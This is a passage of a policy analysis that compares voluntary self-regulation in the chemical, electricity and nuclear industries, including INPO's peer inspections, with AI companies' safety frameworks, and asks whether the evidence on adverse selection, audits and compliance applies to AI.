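Lenox sorts companies by whether they join a scheme and whether they adopt its practices. Leaders do both, laggards join without adopting the practices, loners adopt them without joining, and free riders do neither. Shanghai AI Lab acted as a loner when it published a framework without having signed a pledge. Mistral looks more like a laggard under the Seoul commitments, at least on the promise to publish a framework.

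A scheme's rules may affect how many laggards it attracts. *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, a 2003 study by Lenox and Nash, compares four trade-association programmes. In a working paper from the same year, Lenox draws on this research to argue that programmes without explicit penalties are likely to suffer from adverse selection, meaning that they disproportionately attract poor performers.

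The chemical industry's experience suggests that a rule allowing expulsion isn't enough if companies don't expect the association to use it. Trade associations also differ in their members, products and public image, so a comparison of four of them can't isolate the effect of expulsion.

Certification programmes often have the opposite problem. STAP warns that companies with good practices are the most likely to join, which leaves the programme little to improve. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that ISO 14001 attracted those with better environmental records, which then improved further. It contrasts this with earlier findings on programmes without outside checks. Outside audits may therefore discourage the worst companies from joining. It is less certain that audits also improve the companies that join, since King and colleagues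 found that certification added little beyond having a management system.

In 2008, Darnall and Sides pooled studies of voluntary environmental programmes that covered more than 30,000 firms. Participants did worse environmentally than companies that stayed out, according to a report in the trade magazine Environmental Protection (*Study*, 2008). The EPA had spent $69 million, or 1.6% of its budget, on such programmes the previous year.

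With so many firms, chance is unlikely to explain the result. But a large sample doesn't correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. An average across many programmes is also a poor guide to one with unusually strict checks.

### Early and late joiners

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) tested whether it matters how early a company joins. They studied Climate Challenge, which the electricity industry and the US Department of Energy created when the industry was worried about new greenhouse gas laws. Each company wrote its own commitment for the year 2000 and reported its progress every year. The department did not penalize companies that fell short, and companies could leave at any time. Frontier safety frameworks work in much the same way, since each AI company writes the commitments it will later be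 judged by.

The sample covered 132 large power companies. Of these, 62 helped negotiate the rules and then joined in March 1995, at a ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 stayed out.

The researchers first estimated how likely each company was to join early, join late or stay out, based on factors such as its size and the politics of its state. They then used these probabilities to explain how much carbon dioxide the company emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000, allowing for its fuels, the age of its plants and any mergers. The first step is meant to correct for the fact that some kinds of company are more likely to join than others.

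| Group | Estimated difference from companies that stayed out (tons per megawatt-hour) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.055 | 0.152 |
| Early joiners | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | +0.194 | 0.223 |

Only the result for early joiners is statistically significant, and its size is doubtful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe it as a 14.1% reduction, but in their own example a company's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons, which is about 70%. Their model also compares emission rates between companies, so if early joiners were already cleaner in ways the researchers didn't measure, they could appear to have made cuts they hadn't.

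The early joiners had faced more pressure from politicians and regulators, were more prominent in their states, and had already invested more in controlling air pollution. The late joiners had invested less than even the companies that stayed out. By then, staying out could embarrass a company. In 1995 a non-profit listed Virginia Power among the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the government announced that members had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally, so a late joiner could also assume that the programme would succeed without it.

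There is a sign of the same pattern in AI, since early signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored higher than later ones.

Those scores can't show whether signing changed anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* proposes that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, explaining what they did about each one. These reports would help outsiders judge what the companies would have done anyway.

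### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear operators accepted much stricter checks than members of the other voluntary schemes. They created INPO after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended creating it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO comes close to central verification because it inspects every plant and operators can't choose a more lenient inspector. But it does not look very independent on paper, because its members collectively control it. The utilities pay for it and their chief executives sit on its board, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

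Between visits, INPO monitors data from the plants. In an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." The NRC has also handed some of its oversight of training to INPO.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it succeeded partly because chief executives were involved. INPO gives plants numerical grades, briefs executives after inspections, and brings them together at a conference where they can put pressure on one another. The chemical association also relied on peer pressure, but its members had only self-assessments to compare. INPO's inspectors include staff from other utilities, who know how a plant works and are harder to fool.

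### Why nuclear operators accepted inspection

Nuclear operators have unusually strong reasons to worry about one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. That is why Joseph Rees called his book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. He describes the change in how the industry managed safety after Three Mile Island as a transformation.

The Price-Anderson Act adds a financial reason. It makes operators share the cost of a major accident by paying extra insurance premiums afterwards, which the NRC calls retrospective premiums. If an accident caused $5 billion in damage beyond what the plant's own insurance covers, and 100 reactors shared the bill equally, owners would owe $50 million per reactor, even for an accident a thousand miles away. Devanney, a blogger who harshly criticizes the NRC, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers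 and led directly to INPO.

Devanney also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Camacho reports only that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Either way, a bad inspection can cost an operator money even if the public never hears about it. INPO could also turn to the regulator, as it had done twice by 1994.

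Inspection may also pay for itself. INPO says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility that prevents one saves money and reduces the danger. Cutting pollution rarely gave chemical companies such a direct reward.

### What the evidence on INPO supports

Camacho writes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since operators founded INPO. This is weak evidence that INPO improved safety, because serious accidents are very rare and regulators and operators also learned from Three Mile Island in other ways.

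Unplanned shutdowns happen often enough to study. Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is better evidence, but it depends on a model of what would have happened without INPO. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear and financial regulation, credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. They consider INPO one of several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success, and warn that some of its methods may not suit other industries.

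INPO's success could weaken the official checks that support it. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer inspections. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

New companies are also less willing to join. Of the nine companies in a federal programme to test advanced reactors, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. Oklo said it hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Many of these companies have never run a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that persuaded the utilities. INPO designed its methods for large conventional plants, so some of the newcomers' doubts may be reasonable.

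### Fewer companies to inspect

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine leading AI developers, whereas King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants. One team of inspectors could realistically visit all nine developers in a year, so cost and scale are weaker excuses for leaving AI companies unchecked. INPO is also a more relevant model for AI than for an industry with thousands of members.

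Free-riding should also be less of a problem because large companies have more reason to pay for safety even if others don't, as with DuPont in Responsible Care.

But having few clients makes an auditor less independent. If an audit firm has six equal clients, losing one costs it a sixth of its income. The Gujarat trial's lesson about auditors who depend on the companies they audit is therefore at least as relevant to AI, unless someone else chooses and pays the auditors. Expelling a member is also harder in a small group, because the scheme could lose one of the developers that most need oversight.

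How many companies a scheme needs to cover also depends on the risk. For biological weapons, as with DNA orders, one careless company can undo the others' work, so checking only the leading companies isn't enough if smaller ones can release models that are nearly as capable. For loss of control, a scheme limited to the leading companies would cover much more of the problem.

### No public record of AI safety

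AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions register. Researchers have scored companies' safety documents and disclosures, but neither shows how often a company's safeguards fail. The older findings about symbolic adoption are more worrying for AI because a company that ignored its own framework would be harder to catch than a chemical company whose emissions rose.

Outsiders can test whether a released model gives dangerous help, much as MIT's researchers tested DNA companies by placing orders. They can't test models that a company uses only internally, or see how well it protects its model weights. The DNA test is therefore a good guide mainly for checking released products.

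The lack of a common measure may also discourage companies from disclosing information. Lenox points out that campaigners may target companies that do, because they can examine them. An AI company that reports every incident could look more dangerous than one that reports none. A public count of incidents would help only if companies had to use the same definition and someone checked for incidents they had missed.

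### Promises that keep changing

Researchers could treat Responsible Care membership as roughly the same commitment throughout the 1990s, but AI safety frameworks can change within months. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. A study comparing companies with and without frameworks over several years would therefore group quite different commitments together.

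This makes the older research on compliance less useful for AI, because a company that can rewrite its own promises has less need to break them. Outsiders therefore have to check whether a company has weakened its promises as well as whether it has kept them.

Lenox warns that an industry's "best practice" may itself decline as companies spend less on it. This warning becomes more relevant with AI, because if several AI companies weakened their frameworks together, each could still claim to meet the industry's standard.

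An advantage of frequent revision is that AI companies could respond to evidence of a weakness within months if they wanted to. The chemical association took about 16 years after adopting Responsible Care to require outside certification for every member.

### Competition and shared danger

Competition makes INPO a less reassuring precedent for AI. Most American utilities had regional monopolies in 1979, so sharing what they knew about running a plant safely did not help rivals take their customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and knowledge of how to control a model may also reveal how to build a better one. An AI company that delays a model for safety reasons may also lose sales to a competitor, whereas a utility can sell more electricity if it prevents a shutdown.

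The older findings about companies that do less than they promise therefore probably apply more to AI. Competition can encourage safety, since a hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that can prove its product is reliable. But such a customer has less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, which many frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

AI companies share one of the nuclear industry's main reasons for cooperating, because a disaster at one developer could lead to public anger and strict laws for all of them. This shared risk might eventually produce an INPO for AI, but the chemical industry's experience is a reason for doubt. After Bhopal, chemical companies also shared a damaged reputation, but they created a programme without inspectors. The nuclear industry may have gone further because it also had shared liability, attentive insurers and a regulator that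 could close plants.

AI companies have no general duty to pay for one another's accidents. The European AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, which gives it some of a nuclear regulator's power, but the White House Accord provides nothing similar. Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear industry without destroying it, and operators had time to improve. The worst events that AI frameworks describe might leave companies no time to improve.

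### The argument that the older findings do not transfer

Most of these studies may be a poor guide to AI frameworks, which are mainly meant to prevent rare disasters, because they measured harms that happen every year, such as chemical emissions and forest loss. The closest older evidence is on accidents, which Responsible Care may have reduced even without outside checks. One possible reason is that managers need little supervision to avoid a disaster that would ruin their own company.

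The older averages also come from hundreds or thousands of companies, many of them little known to the public. The leading AI developers are few and well known, and journalists, governments and their own employees watch them closely. In these respects they resemble the early joiners of Climate Challenge more than the average member of a voluntary scheme. Some now also have legal duties, so their frameworks are arguably no longer purely voluntary.

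This is a good reason not to apply the older numbers directly to AI. We cannot conclude from Responsible Care that a safety framework will make an AI company 16% more dangerous, or from Climate Challenge that only the first signatories will keep their promises. The accident evidence is also too weak to support much optimism.

The argument is less convincing when applied to findings about how people check one another. An auditor whose income depends on a client has a reason to be lenient whether the client makes textiles or AI models. Nearly all the DNA consortium members that MIT tested failed, even though they, too, were supposed to prevent a rare disaster. Their customers had seldom put their screening to the test, and an AI company whose safeguards have never faced a serious attack may likewise not know whether they work.
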